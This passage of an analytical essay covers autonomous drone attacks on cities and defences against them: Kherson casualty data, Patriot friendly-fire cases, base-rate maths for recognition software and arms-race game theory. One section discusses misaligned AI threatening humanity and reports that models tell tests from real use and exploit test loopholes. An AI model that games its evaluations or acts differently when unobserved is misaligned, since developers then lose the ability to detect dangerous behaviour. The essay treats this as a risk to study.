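He also wrote, in a passage published by CNAS (2018), that the disagreement was as much about politics and institutions as engineering. This seems right. Russell and his co-authors called mass launches an "inescapable logical consequence" of autonomy, but autonomy removes only the need for pilots. An attacker still has to buy, store and test thousands of machines and move them without the police noticing.

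### Choussat's argument

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, revived the film's warning in July 2026. He argues that people misjudge how close such weapons are because they look at what armies need. On a battlefield, an autonomous drone has to tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and find the weak points of vehicles, which is why humans still choose most targets. A drone meant to kill civilians at random needs none of these abilities, so software that is useless to an army could be good enough for that purpose.

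He then goes through the defences. Jamming fails against a drone that makes its own decisions. Interceptors work poorly against small drones, which may cost less than the shot that stops them and can hide among trees and buildings until it is too late. Nets have gaps, and a drone that gets past a net can fly freely underneath. He thinks electromagnetic weapons are the best candidate, but walls shield any drones behind them. Defenders must also install all of these in advance, so an attacker can study them and plan around them. He concludes that such defences can work locally but will struggle to cover a whole city.

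In his scenario, most of the harm comes after the first attack. Drones that remained in the city would keep survivors indoors and rescuers out, and people would die over the following weeks from lack of food and medical care.

Choussat's case is strongest on the limits of each defence. Fibre-optic drones are in daily use, airport radar struggles with small quadcopters, and nets have visible gaps. The British microwave tests succeeded, but they took place on a range in Wales and are weak evidence of how the weapon would perform among tower blocks.

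Choussat is extrapolating when he describes the attacking machine. He says drones have been able to map buildings and find people inside since 2022, but they typically cost tens of thousands of dollars and are used for reconnaissance. He expects a disposable version to cost a few thousand dollars or less, because it could do without the better sensors, and he treats the remaining work as mostly integration. But integration may be the hard part. The Delft interceptor caught a real drone in only three of six attempts, in open sky and with people standing by to help. Choussat also assumes that thousands of drones could do across a city, for weeks, what one can do in a building, which has not yet happened in any war. He calls cheap swarms inevitable, but says they may be 5, 10 or 15 years away.

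One objection to Choussat's argument is that people who want to kill civilians at random have simpler methods, such as driving a truck into a crowd. This works fairly well against the fear of small terrorist groups, but less well against his main worry, weak states looking for a deterrent. He argues that chemical weapons are hard to spread across a city and that biological ones threaten their users too, while drones could threaten a whole city without the harm spreading beyond it. A government might want that threat even if it never meant to carry it out, though it would still have to fear retaliation, possibly nuclear.

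A small group would also struggle to prepare a swarm attack in secret, because the software needs repeated testing. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 showed that drones launched secretly inside a country can bypass its air defences, but Ukraine was a state at war and had an intelligence service and a large drone industry.

Small drones also have a short range, so an attacker has to bring them close to the city first, which gives border guards, customs officers and intelligence services a chance to find them. The study of plots against aircraft and trains likewise found that much depends on what happens before the attack. Against a small group, this early work may protect a city better than any number of robots, but it would do little for a city a few kilometres from an enemy army.

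Choussat therefore makes a good case that no existing defence could protect a whole city from a large autonomous attack. His case that such an attack is near, or that many groups could carry one out, is much weaker.

### Kherson

The closest real example is Kherson, a Ukrainian city on the west bank of the Dnipro. Russian forces hold the opposite bank and fly small piloted drones across the river. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 drone strikes in the Antonivka and Dniprovskyi areas that appeared to deliberately target civilians or civilian objects. In eight cases, video posted on Telegram channels linked to the Russian military confirmed witnesses' accounts. The aid organisation Humanity & Inclusion (2025) reports that a UN commission of inquiry concluded such attacks may amount to crimes against humanity.

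The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine found that short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 across the country between February 2022 and April 2025, according to Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* reports that Kherson region had 179 of the dead and 1,481 of the injured, or 62% of the casualties in territory held by Ukraine.

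These counts cover the two sides unequally. Investigators from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine visited Kherson for the report *Deadly drones* (2025) and worked out where more than 100 Russian drone videos from the region were filmed, but no comparable Ukrainian footage was public. The investigators also have no access to occupied territory, so they cannot check most Russian claims of civilian deaths there.

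The toll grew sharply in 2026. The next table combines the mission's monthly figures from The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025), the UN human rights office's series *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026), UA.News and a Bulgarian report, *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026). The right-hand column covers all weapons because the monthly reports do not break down drone casualties by city.

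| Month | Short-range drones, all Ukraine | Kherson city, all weapons |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 42 killed, 283 injured | – |
| February 2026 | 52 killed, 222 injured | – |
| May 2026 | 64 killed, 539 injured | – |
| June 2026 | 89 killed, 588 injured | 18 killed, 236 injured |
| July 2026 | 111 killed, 710 injured | 34 killed, 424 injured |
| September 2026 | 87 killed, 475 injured | 16 killed, 202 injured |
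| October 2026 | 68 killed, 380 injured | 6 killed, 105 injured (whole region) |

April 2025 was the worst month up to then. OHCHR reported that by May 2026 short-range drones were the main cause of civilian casualties near the front. It recorded a new monthly high in June, which July then exceeded. In the last five months in the table, 419 people were killed and 2,692 injured, more than in the first 38 months of the war.

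Nets hang over Kherson's streets and main roads to protect against drones, jammers cut the links of some drones, and many drivers carry small receivers that pick up a drone's video signal. The UN counts casualties but not attacks, so its figures can't show what share of the drones these measures stopped. They probably reduced casualties, but they did not prevent July's record toll.

Receivers and jammers are useless against fibre-optic drones. Nets protect only the roads they cover, and people also have to cross yards and side streets. Interceptors have little time to react, since a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 5 km in three minutes. Choussat says defenders usually save interceptors for larger, more expensive drones on predictable routes. Ukraine's General Staff claims to stop about 91% of Lancet and Molniya drones, but it has not published a separate figure for the small quadcopters used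 to hunt people in Kherson.

The fall in casualties in October is hard to interpret. The UN mission thought a local ceasefire might partly explain it. Libnanews' *Kherson* (2026) dates the truce from 27 October to 1 November, so it covered only the last five days of October. If casualties had continued at September's rate until the truce and then stopped completely, the city alone would have had about 190 that month, but the whole region had 111. Fewer attacks, better protection or worse weather could account for the rest of the fall. By 2 November, after the truce ended, drones were injuring people in the city again.

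Kherson partly resembles Choussat's besieged city. Frontliner reports that drones threaten cars, ambulances, aid deliveries and the roads people need to escape, and that people can't tell from a national air-raid alert when a particular trip is safe. Tom Fletcher, the UN humanitarian chief, drove from Mykolaiv to Kherson in August along what residents call the "Road of Death". He said that "easily available means to kill are outstripping accountability", according to JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians* (2026).

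However, the killing has been on a much smaller scale than in Choussat's scenario. Up to April 2025, the drones in Kherson region injured about eight people for each one they killed. People still live in the city, and supplies still reach it. But each of these drones generally needed a pilot. Autonomous drones could make places like Kherson much more dangerous if the need for pilots is the main limit on attacks, but they would change less if the main limits are the supply of drones, the nets and people's caution.

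### Airports and large events

In peacetime, the law limits who may stop a drone. American law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down or taking over its controls can be a federal crime. In 2018 Congress gave the departments of Homeland Security and Justice limited power to do both, and in December 2025 it extended that power to trained state and local police. A stadium owner may watch for drones but must leave stopping them to these authorities. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to let the federal police shoot drones down.

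Shooting down a drone can be unwise even when it is permitted. On 22 September 2025 Copenhagen airport stopped flights for nearly four hours after reports of large drones nearby. The police chose not to fire because there were passengers, aircraft and fuel stores below. Ten days later Munich airport suspended flights overnight, which affected nearly 3,000 passengers. Stopping flights protects people in the air, but it also gives anyone who wants to disrupt an airport what they want, and sometimes there may be no drone at all. The police never found a culprit after drone sightings disrupted about 1,000 flights at London's Gatwick airport in 2018.

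At large events, police prefer to find the pilot, or to take over the drone's radio link and land it somewhere safe. These methods suit the usual offender, a hobbyist who has ignored a flight ban. Against an autonomous drone, police would need physical weapons, which are much more dangerous to use above a crowd.

False alarms limit how quickly defenders can act. A system that watched 1,000 harmless flights a day over a large city and wrongly labelled one in a thousand as hostile would raise about one false alarm a day, even if a real attack never came. Crews in wartime Kyiv can accept that error rate, but a police force in London or Chicago that fired at every alarm would soon injure somebody.

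To prepare for the 2026 football World Cup, the United States gave the host states and the Washington area $250 million for counter-drone equipment. Such spending is hard to judge by results, because almost every match ends without a drone attack whether or not the stadium is guarded. Realistic tests with uncooperative drones would be better evidence.

### Nets, screens and shelters

Passive measures protect people without attacking the drone. They avoid some of the worst problems of defending a city, as the table shows.

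| Measure | Must identify the drone | Needs warning | Main weakness in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Usually | Yes | Useless against drones without a link; disrupts other radio users |
| Interceptors and guns | Yes | Yes | Debris, stray bullets, short sight lines |
| High-power microwaves | Yes | Yes | Buildings block the beam; may damage other electronics |
| Nets over streets | No | No | Gaps, damage and upkeep |
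| Screens on windows and doors | No | No | People have to go out |
| Shelters | No | Yes | People may not reach them in time and cannot stay for long |

Nets work in fog and at night, need no trained crew and don't run out of ammunition, though each hit may leave a hole. Unlike an interceptor, a net also can't chase an ambulance helicopter misidentified as a Shahed. But a net protects only the street it covers, whereas an interceptor crew can defend several streets from the same place. Nets therefore make most sense where many people have to pass, such as a hospital entrance or the only road out of town.

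Nets also do little against heavier weapons. In October 2026 long-range missiles and drones caused 55% of Ukraine's civilian casualties, while short-range drones caused 19%, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026) and the Bulgarian report. Against a Shahed, people need a solid shelter and enough time to reach it. In early December Kyiv endured three days of nearly continuous daytime drone attacks, longer than most people can stay in a basement, and attacks across Ukraine killed and injured people at home, in shops and while travelling. Shelters also don't protect the power supply, and Russia's attacks in October left much of the country with rolling blackouts.

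Passive measures such as nets and screens probably work best behind active ones such as interceptors, because the two fail for different reasons. Suppose 100 small drones attack a district, interceptors stop 60% of them, and nets and screens stop half of the rest. Then 20 reach people. If fog cuts the interceptors' success rate to 20%, 40 reach people, but without the nets and screens 80 would. A city can also put up many of these barriers before it has worked out how to identify drones and shoot them down safely.

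## Errors, capture and shared faults in protective machines

A protective machine can let a hostile drone through or attack something harmless, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. Recognition software typically scores each object on how likely it is to be hostile, and the defenders choose the score at which they act.

The best threshold depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of objects in the sky that are hostile. Suppose people fly 100,000 drones over a city in a few months and ten of them are hostile. On a lenient setting, the software recognises 99% of hostile drones and mislabels 1% of harmless ones. That sounds accurate, but it produces about 1,000 false alarms and 10 true ones, so an alarm is right only about 1% of the time. The general formula is:

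*P*(hostile, given an alarm) = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *s* is the share of hostile drones the software recognises, *f* is the share of harmless drones it mislabels, and *b* is the base rate.

On a stricter setting, the same software might recognise 90% of hostile drones and mislabel one harmless drone in 10,000. The table compares the two settings in the city and in a wartime night raid with 500 hostile drones and 20 friendly aircraft.

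| Situation | Setting | Hostile drones missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City in peacetime | Lenient | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| City in peacetime | Strict | 1 | 10 | 47% |
| Night raid | Lenient | 5 | 0.2 | Over 99.9% |
| Night raid | Strict | 50 | 0.002 | Over 99.9% |

In the raid, the lenient setting catches 45 more drones, but the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a target in about one raid in five. In the city, it catches on average one more drone and adds 990 false alarms.

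Defenders also have to consider what they might hit by mistake. If a shot is sure to hit, it is worth taking when the probability that the target is hostile exceeds *M* / (*M* + *H*), where *M* is the harm from a mistaken shot and *H* is the damage a hostile drone would do. Suppose *H* is $1 million. If the object might instead be a $20,000 parcel drone, defenders should fire when it is more than 2% likely to be hostile. If it might instead be a light aircraft with people aboard, a loss they value at $50 million, they need to be 98% sure it is hostile.

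A second sensor can remove most false alarms. If a camera as accurate as the lenient software checks every alarm in the city, the 1,000 false alarms fall to about 10, and the camera rejects only about 1% of the true ones. This assumes that the camera and the software make mistakes independently, but an oddly shaped aircraft may confuse both.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how several safeguards failed together.

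The Patriot's computer identified missiles partly by their flight path, and the Tornado's descent matched its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The inquiry thought these criteria, which covered many missiles from around the world, should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. The battery then sent an identification signal, to which a friendly aircraft should automatically reply with a code. The Tornado didn't reply, most likely because its equipment had lost power without a warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft in the area.

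The crew fired at a target that software had identified. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. Their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew controlled the weapon, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer.

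In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), records that somebody approved the shot. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot also mistakenly tracked a third aircraft, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

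The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's design was poorly suited to the 2003 Iraq war. The system worked largely automatically, as it would need to under heavy missile attack. But in thirty days of fighting, Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

The base rate therefore mattered as much here as in the city. Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. But friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, which called that rate unacceptable.

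The same system also stopped all nine missiles, although the board counted one of these as only probable. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success. Slower or more cautious crews might have let a missile through. The board recommended giving operators more control, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repairing the encrypted identification system, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

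Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it well. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the laboratory's researchers asked the Army to re-examine how much expertise a Patriot crew needs.

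### Friendly fire since 2024

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command confirmed the mistake the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), and said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. The Congressional Research Service also lists the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

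The military blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which might suggest ground-based missile batteries. But unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the fighter may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Central Command declined to comment on the fighter's role. If these accounts are right, a human pilot decided to fire, and the incident shows how easily people misidentify aircraft during a mixed attack but does not count against automated batteries.

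A few days earlier, on 26 February, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. Lawmakers told Funk and Toropin (2026) that the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. *Pentagon Used Laser to Mistakenly Take Down CBP Drone* (Quesada, 2026) quotes an official statement that called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. *Drone that LOCUST laser shot down on border was small* (The War Zone, 2026) reports that three members of Congress criticised what they saw as poor coordination between the agencies. If they were right, the mistake was mainly human, and a shared list of planned flights might have prevented it more reliably than better recognition software.

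People also made most of the known mistakes in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby aircraft carrier and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes the US Navy's investigation, which found that the crew could have avoided the incident entirely. Investigators blamed a rapid series of missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

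These three cases show that human decisions are not always safe. A fair judgement of an automated defence would compare its mistakes with those of human crews facing the same attack.

### Human supervision in a massed attack

Saturation makes supervision much harder. Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to check a target before approving a shot, and 100 drones come within reach over four minutes. The operator can check 16 of them. Checking all 100 would take seven operators, or one operator spending 2.4 seconds on each.

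The defenders could refuse to fire at the other 84, and most of those would get through. They could let the operator approve whole groups of targets. Or they could let the software fire unless the operator stops it. That would keep up with the raid, but the veto would be worthless for any target the operator had no time to examine. In the night raid above, this would usually work well, since nearly everything in the sky was hostile. The danger is greatest for the few friendly aircraft, including any fighters that take off to help.

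People can do part of the supervising before an attack, so that it takes no time during one. They can limit where and when a weapon operates, narrow the criteria for a target, and agree corridors in which it never fires. But a corridor protects aircraft only if flight planners and weapon controllers work together. The Tornado's crew followed procedures that did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles were likely to fly.

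American policy doesn't require a person to authorise each engagement. Even Colonel Marc Pelini, who was then in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said in February 2021 that it did. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong".

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 waives its senior review for some supervised defences that attack equipment. The waiver includes systems that defend bases against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt.

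In 2012, the Department of Defense exempted such supervised weapons only when they defended installations and platforms with people in them. In 2023, it extended the exemption to the defence of drones and robotic vehicles that are already deployed. Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this makes it easier to develop an armed ground robot, because its weapon can count as self-defence.

The need for speed justifies the exemption, but the exemption relies on an operator being able to stop the weapon during the fastest attacks, when there is least time to do so. Restricting the weapon to attacking equipment also protects people less than it appears to. In 2003 the Patriot's software classified two crewed aircraft as missiles, so a rule against targeting people would not have prevented either shot.

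The rules may become looser still. In June 2026, a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, so the exemption may already have changed. The military had also revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text envisages AI starting actions while humans monitor them, and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official insisted that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

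### Deceiving or seizing the defenders

An enemy can also deliberately cause a protective machine to fail. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the 2023 directive lists jamming, decoys, cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the possible causes of failure.

The patterns that Russell imagined on tanks and lamp posts need not be conspicuous. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that researchers had made software identify a school bus as an ostrich by making invisible changes to the image. They had also fooled software with real objects. Nearly invisible marks on a plastic turtle made software classify it as a rifle, and similar changes to a speed limit sign made software read it as a stop sign.

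Such tricks could hide hostile drones from a protective machine or make it waste interceptors on harmless objects. They might even make it attack friendly aircraft, which could do more harm than the drones it was meant to stop.

Russell said there would be "extreme value" in getting a copy of an enemy's recognition code, since it shows which patterns will fool the software. Interceptor drones are rather exposed to this because Russian analysts can take apart those that miss and come down in Russian-held territory, as Ukrainian analysts did with the V2U. Defenders should therefore assume that an enemy will eventually have a copy of their code. They can retrain the software regularly, combine it with radar, which surface patterns don't affect in the same way, and employ people to try to fool it before the enemy does. Russell recommended such testing for autonomous weapons generally, but thought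 it would be very hard to anticipate all the tricks that would emerge in a war.

Seizing control of the machines could do more damage than deceiving them. An enemy inside the control network might switch off the interceptors just before a raid, or send them at friendly aircraft. Even an unarmed interceptor is dangerous when it flies at 300 km/h. The enemy could also stay hidden and use the defenders' sensors to find gaps in their coverage.

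A control link lets a person call off a mistaken attack, but it also gives an enemy a possible way in. Removing the link closes that route, but then nobody can stop the machine. One compromise is a link that can only cancel attacks. An enemy who seizes it can disable the defence but can't direct the machine against its owners. The 2012 directive dealt with the simpler problem of a lost link by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not start choosing new targets when communications failed.

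Designers can also put limits in hardware, where a software change can't remove them. Russell suggested a similar limit for a treaty on autonomous weapons: piloted drones would have a physical gap between the onboard computer and the weapon's firing circuit, so that a software update couldn't make them autonomous. The idea would suit a turret better than a ramming interceptor, which has no firing circuit and does its damage by collision.

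### One fault in every copy

Unlike human crews, interceptors with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. For example, they might all fail to recognise a newly painted drone. Suppose each of 1,000 interceptors has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given night. About ten fail, and the defenders can easily replace them with spares. Now suppose the interceptors are otherwise reliable but share a flaw that an unusual condition triggers on one night in a hundred. The average is still ten failures a night, but all 1,000 interceptors fail on the same night, along with any spares that run the same software. An enemy who discovers the condition and can create it can make the whole defence fail on the night of an attack.

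The Tornado case involved faults of this kind. The missing cockpit warning came from the aircraft's design, so other Tornados could have lost their identification signal without their crews noticing. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended changing the installation so that every type of failure would trigger the warning. The Patriot was programmed with overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, so any other battery with the same settings could have made the same mistake.

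Shared software lets engineers correct a fault once and send the correction to every machine, which is a large advantage. A bad update spreads just as quickly, so it is safer to install a new version on a few machines first.

Defenders can also divide the fleet between two programs. If each program has a 1% chance of failing on a given night, they lose half their interceptors about one night in 50 and the whole fleet one night in 10,000, compared with losing the whole fleet one night in 100 if they use a single program. This again assumes that the programs fail independently. Programs from two companies may have the same blind spots if both were trained on the same videos of past interceptions. Using two programs also costs more and complicates training and repairs, and it doesn't protect against the failure of anything else the machines share, such as the Starshield connection that many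 of Ukraine's faster interceptors use.

### Hostile AI that nobody controls

So far, people have directed the hostile machines. Some researchers worry that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, might gain enough power to threaten humanity. One proposal is to build a trustworthy AI to defend against it.

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short online essay, argues that such a defender would itself need dangerous abilities. This is a narrower claim than the general argument that attackers and defenders can draw on the same technology. It runs roughly as follows:

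1. A misaligned AI could do catastrophic harm by exploiting weaknesses in computer systems or in society.
2. A defender has to find those weaknesses and close them, or prevent such an AI from arising or gaining resources.
3. Finding a weakness takes much the same knowledge whether one wants to exploit it or repair it.
4. The defender could therefore do about as much damage as the attacker, given the same resources.

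The essay's main analogy is computer security, where criminal hackers can become good security specialists and specialists could write malicious software if they wanted to. Similarly, police who fight armed terrorists need to be able to shoot. The essay concludes that a weak AI cannot permanently defend anyone against a strong one. It says that its argument is not well worked out and that its thesis may be too strong.

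One reply is that a defender can have narrow abilities. The essay concedes that general countermeasures can block a whole category of attack without anyone finding each weakness. For example, a mathematical proof can show that a program has no flaws of a certain type, and producing one takes very different skills from hacking. Physical defences are a clearer case, since a net over a street stops drones and has no dangerous abilities. But a narrow defence covers only the methods its designers thought of, and a capable AI could switch to another. Protecting people indefinitely, as the thesis requires, would take many narrow defences and constant work to add more.

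Defenders might also outnumber attackers. Many limited AIs could each watch one network or check one part of a program, and none would need the abilities of the whole group. This should work best when the job divides easily, as searching software for flaws does. It works less well when a task needs more ability than any of them has, just as a thousand slow interceptors can't chase down a jet drone. If all the defenders are copies of one model, they may also share its faults, including any misaligned goal.

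A third possibility is to rely on better resources. The thesis is about what two AIs could do with equal resources, but governments and companies currently control the power stations, factories and nearly all the large computers. A less capable defender might win if people denied its opponent access to these. This partly fits the essay's claim that a defender may need less of some abilities than the attacker. But the advantage lasts only until the hostile AI acquires its own resources, and a defender with enormous resources would be more dangerous if it were misaligned.

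The thesis is strongest for software, where finding a flaw is most of the work of exploiting it, and weakest for physical barriers. The replies show that a defender need not match every ability of its opponent, but not that a collection of harmless defenders would be enough.

There is little evidence about whether AI will favour attack or defence overall. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that the technology is mostly neutral but that attack is often easier, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than defending against every threat. They add that a system can favour attack in one field and defence in another, and that the overall balance is unclear.

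The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), makes no specific policy recommendations, so it neither endorses nor rejects defensive AI. It reports growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber attacks, and it treats making society more resilient as part of managing the risks, alongside technical safeguards. It also finds that general-purpose models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers may fail to detect dangerous abilities before release. A defensive AI built on such a model could pass its tests and still behave differently in use. Engineers can test a narrow interceptor more thoroughly by flying it against real targets and counting how often it hits the wrong one.

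## How defensive machines affect arms races and treaties

A government may buy interceptor drones only to protect its own people, but neighbours who can't be sure of that may build attack drones in response. Protective robots could ease this security dilemma or make it worse.

### Jervis's four situations

The best-known account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. He argued that the dilemma is severe in some conditions and almost disappears in others, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Attack has the advantage when armies can take territory more easily than they can hold their own, or when a defender must spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar the attacker spends.

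| | States cannot tell the weapons apart | States can tell the weapons apart |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states must arm as if they planned to invade | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; an aggressor's purchases give warning |
| Defence has the advantage | A milder dilemma: states can be safe with forces too weak to conquer each other | "Doubly stable": peaceful states buy only defensive weapons, and these work |

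Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage also matter. In 1914 European generals expected attack to have the advantage and hurried to mobilise, but machine guns and trenches favoured defence.

Whether drones favour offence or defence depends on where and when they are used. Along a front line, they probably help the side holding ground. Over the cities behind the front, Ukraine's interceptors seemed to have given defence the advantage by May 2026, but Russia's jet drones took it away within three months. A government choosing what to buy therefore can't assume that today's balance will last as long as the equipment.

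### Telling interceptors from attack drones

Which column interceptors belong in depends on what a neighbour can observe. Four features might give their purpose away.

| Feature | Interceptor drones | Attack drones | Value as a sign of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 300 km/h, with newer models above 500 km/h | 185 km/h for a Shahed, about 550 km/h for a jet drone | Poor, because the speeds overlap |
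| Range | Roughly 10–25 km | A few kilometres for small quadcopters, hundreds for a Shahed | Good far from a border, poor close to one |
| Payload | None, or a small charge | Small on quadcopters, much larger on a Shahed | Good for large drones, poor for small ones |
| Software | Recognises aircraft | Recognises vehicles, people or terrain, or follows coordinates | Poor, because an update can change it unseen |

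Range is probably the most useful of these. An interceptor that flies 25 km cannot threaten a capital 300 km away, and reaching that far would take a different aircraft. But a crew stationed 5 km from the border could use the same interceptor to hit anything within 20 km on the other side, so the people living there have good reason to worry.

It may be easier to tell whether a drone is meant for defence by looking at the rest of the force than at the drone itself. Interceptors need radars and trained crews near the places they protect, whereas a government planning an attack might gather its drones near the border. Fixed defences are even easier to recognise, because nets are no use for an invasion and a microwave weapon with a range of 1 km threatens little unless someone moves it.

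Interceptors are only partly distinguishable from offensive weapons, and they are becoming less so. To catch jet drones, Ukraine needs faster interceptors, whose engines and airframes are similar to those of a small cruise missile.

### A game between two neighbours

Suppose two neighbours, West and East, each decide whether to build attack drones. The table shows how well each does on a scale from 0 to 10, with West's score first.

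| | East holds back | East builds |
|---|---|---|
| West holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| West builds | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both governments do best if both hold back. A government that builds drones while the other holds back gets a payoff of only 7, because drones cost money and a peaceful government gains nothing from frightening its neighbour. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. Jervis used the same game to explain the security dilemma.

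West's choice depends on *q*, the probability that East holds back. West expects 10*q* points from holding back and 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*) from building, so holding back is better only if *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

Now suppose West starts out 70% sure that East is peaceful. A peaceful East would still buy interceptors half the time, because it fears raids from some third country. A hostile East would certainly buy attack drones. West then sees a new factory turning out small, fast drones and can't tell which kind they are. The chance that East is peaceful falls to

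0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3) = 54%

This is just below the 57% that West needs, so West builds attack drones even though it still thinks East is probably peaceful. If East is peaceful, it now faces attack drones and builds its own. Although both sides wanted only safety, each scores 4.

If West could tell interceptors from attack drones, it would build only when it saw attack drones. Its average score across all the possibilities would rise from 6.1 to 8.2. With these numbers, even an inspector who was right only 54% of the time would bring West back above the threshold. If West had started out only 50% sure of East, the inspector would have to be right about 73% of the time.

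Effective interceptors also help West directly, by limiting the damage if it wrongly trusts East. Suppose West can buy interceptors instead of attack drones. They take one point off its score, so it scores 9 if East is peaceful, but if East attacks it scores 3 instead of 0. Buying interceptors is then better than building attack drones whenever *q* is above 33%. West's *q* is 54%, so it would choose interceptors and leave East unthreatened. But if East can't recognise West's interceptors, it sees a suspicious factory across the border and has to make the same calculation.

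The scores are invented, and real governments make such choices repeatedly and can talk to each other. More importantly, the hostile East in this example buys only attack drones, while a real aggressor might also buy interceptors because they would help it attack.

### Protection that helps an attacker

Jervis pointed out that anti-aircraft weapons can support an attack, although they seem purely defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come to them. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in October 1973 without the air defences that covered the battlefield. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, which kept the Israeli air force at a distance. When Egyptian tanks later pushed east beyond most of that cover, they suffered heavy losses.

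Interceptor drones could protect an advancing army from an opponent's attack drones, and the more mobile they are, the better they suit this role. Putting interceptors on trucks lets a country protect many sites with a small stock, but the same trucks can follow an armoured column across a border. Measures that make defence cheaper can therefore make it harder for other countries to recognise as defence.

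Protection can also weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. Suppose two states each have 100 nuclear missiles, and one also has a shield that can stop ten. The shield is almost useless against a full attack, because 90 missiles get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 90 missiles on the ground, the shield may stop all ten that remain. A weak shield can be much more useful to the side that attacks first, and the rival has to take that into account even if the owner does not plan to strike first.

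Kallenborn discusses a robotic version of this danger in *Swords and Shields*. Some researchers think that large networks of underwater sensors, together with uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft, could locate every missile submarine. A country might build such a network to guard its own coast, but its rivals would fear losing all their submarines in one strike. Kallenborn doubts it would be so simple, because a network that size would be hard to run and the submarines it found would be hard to hit. He still thinks any real risk to nuclear stability would have outsized effects.

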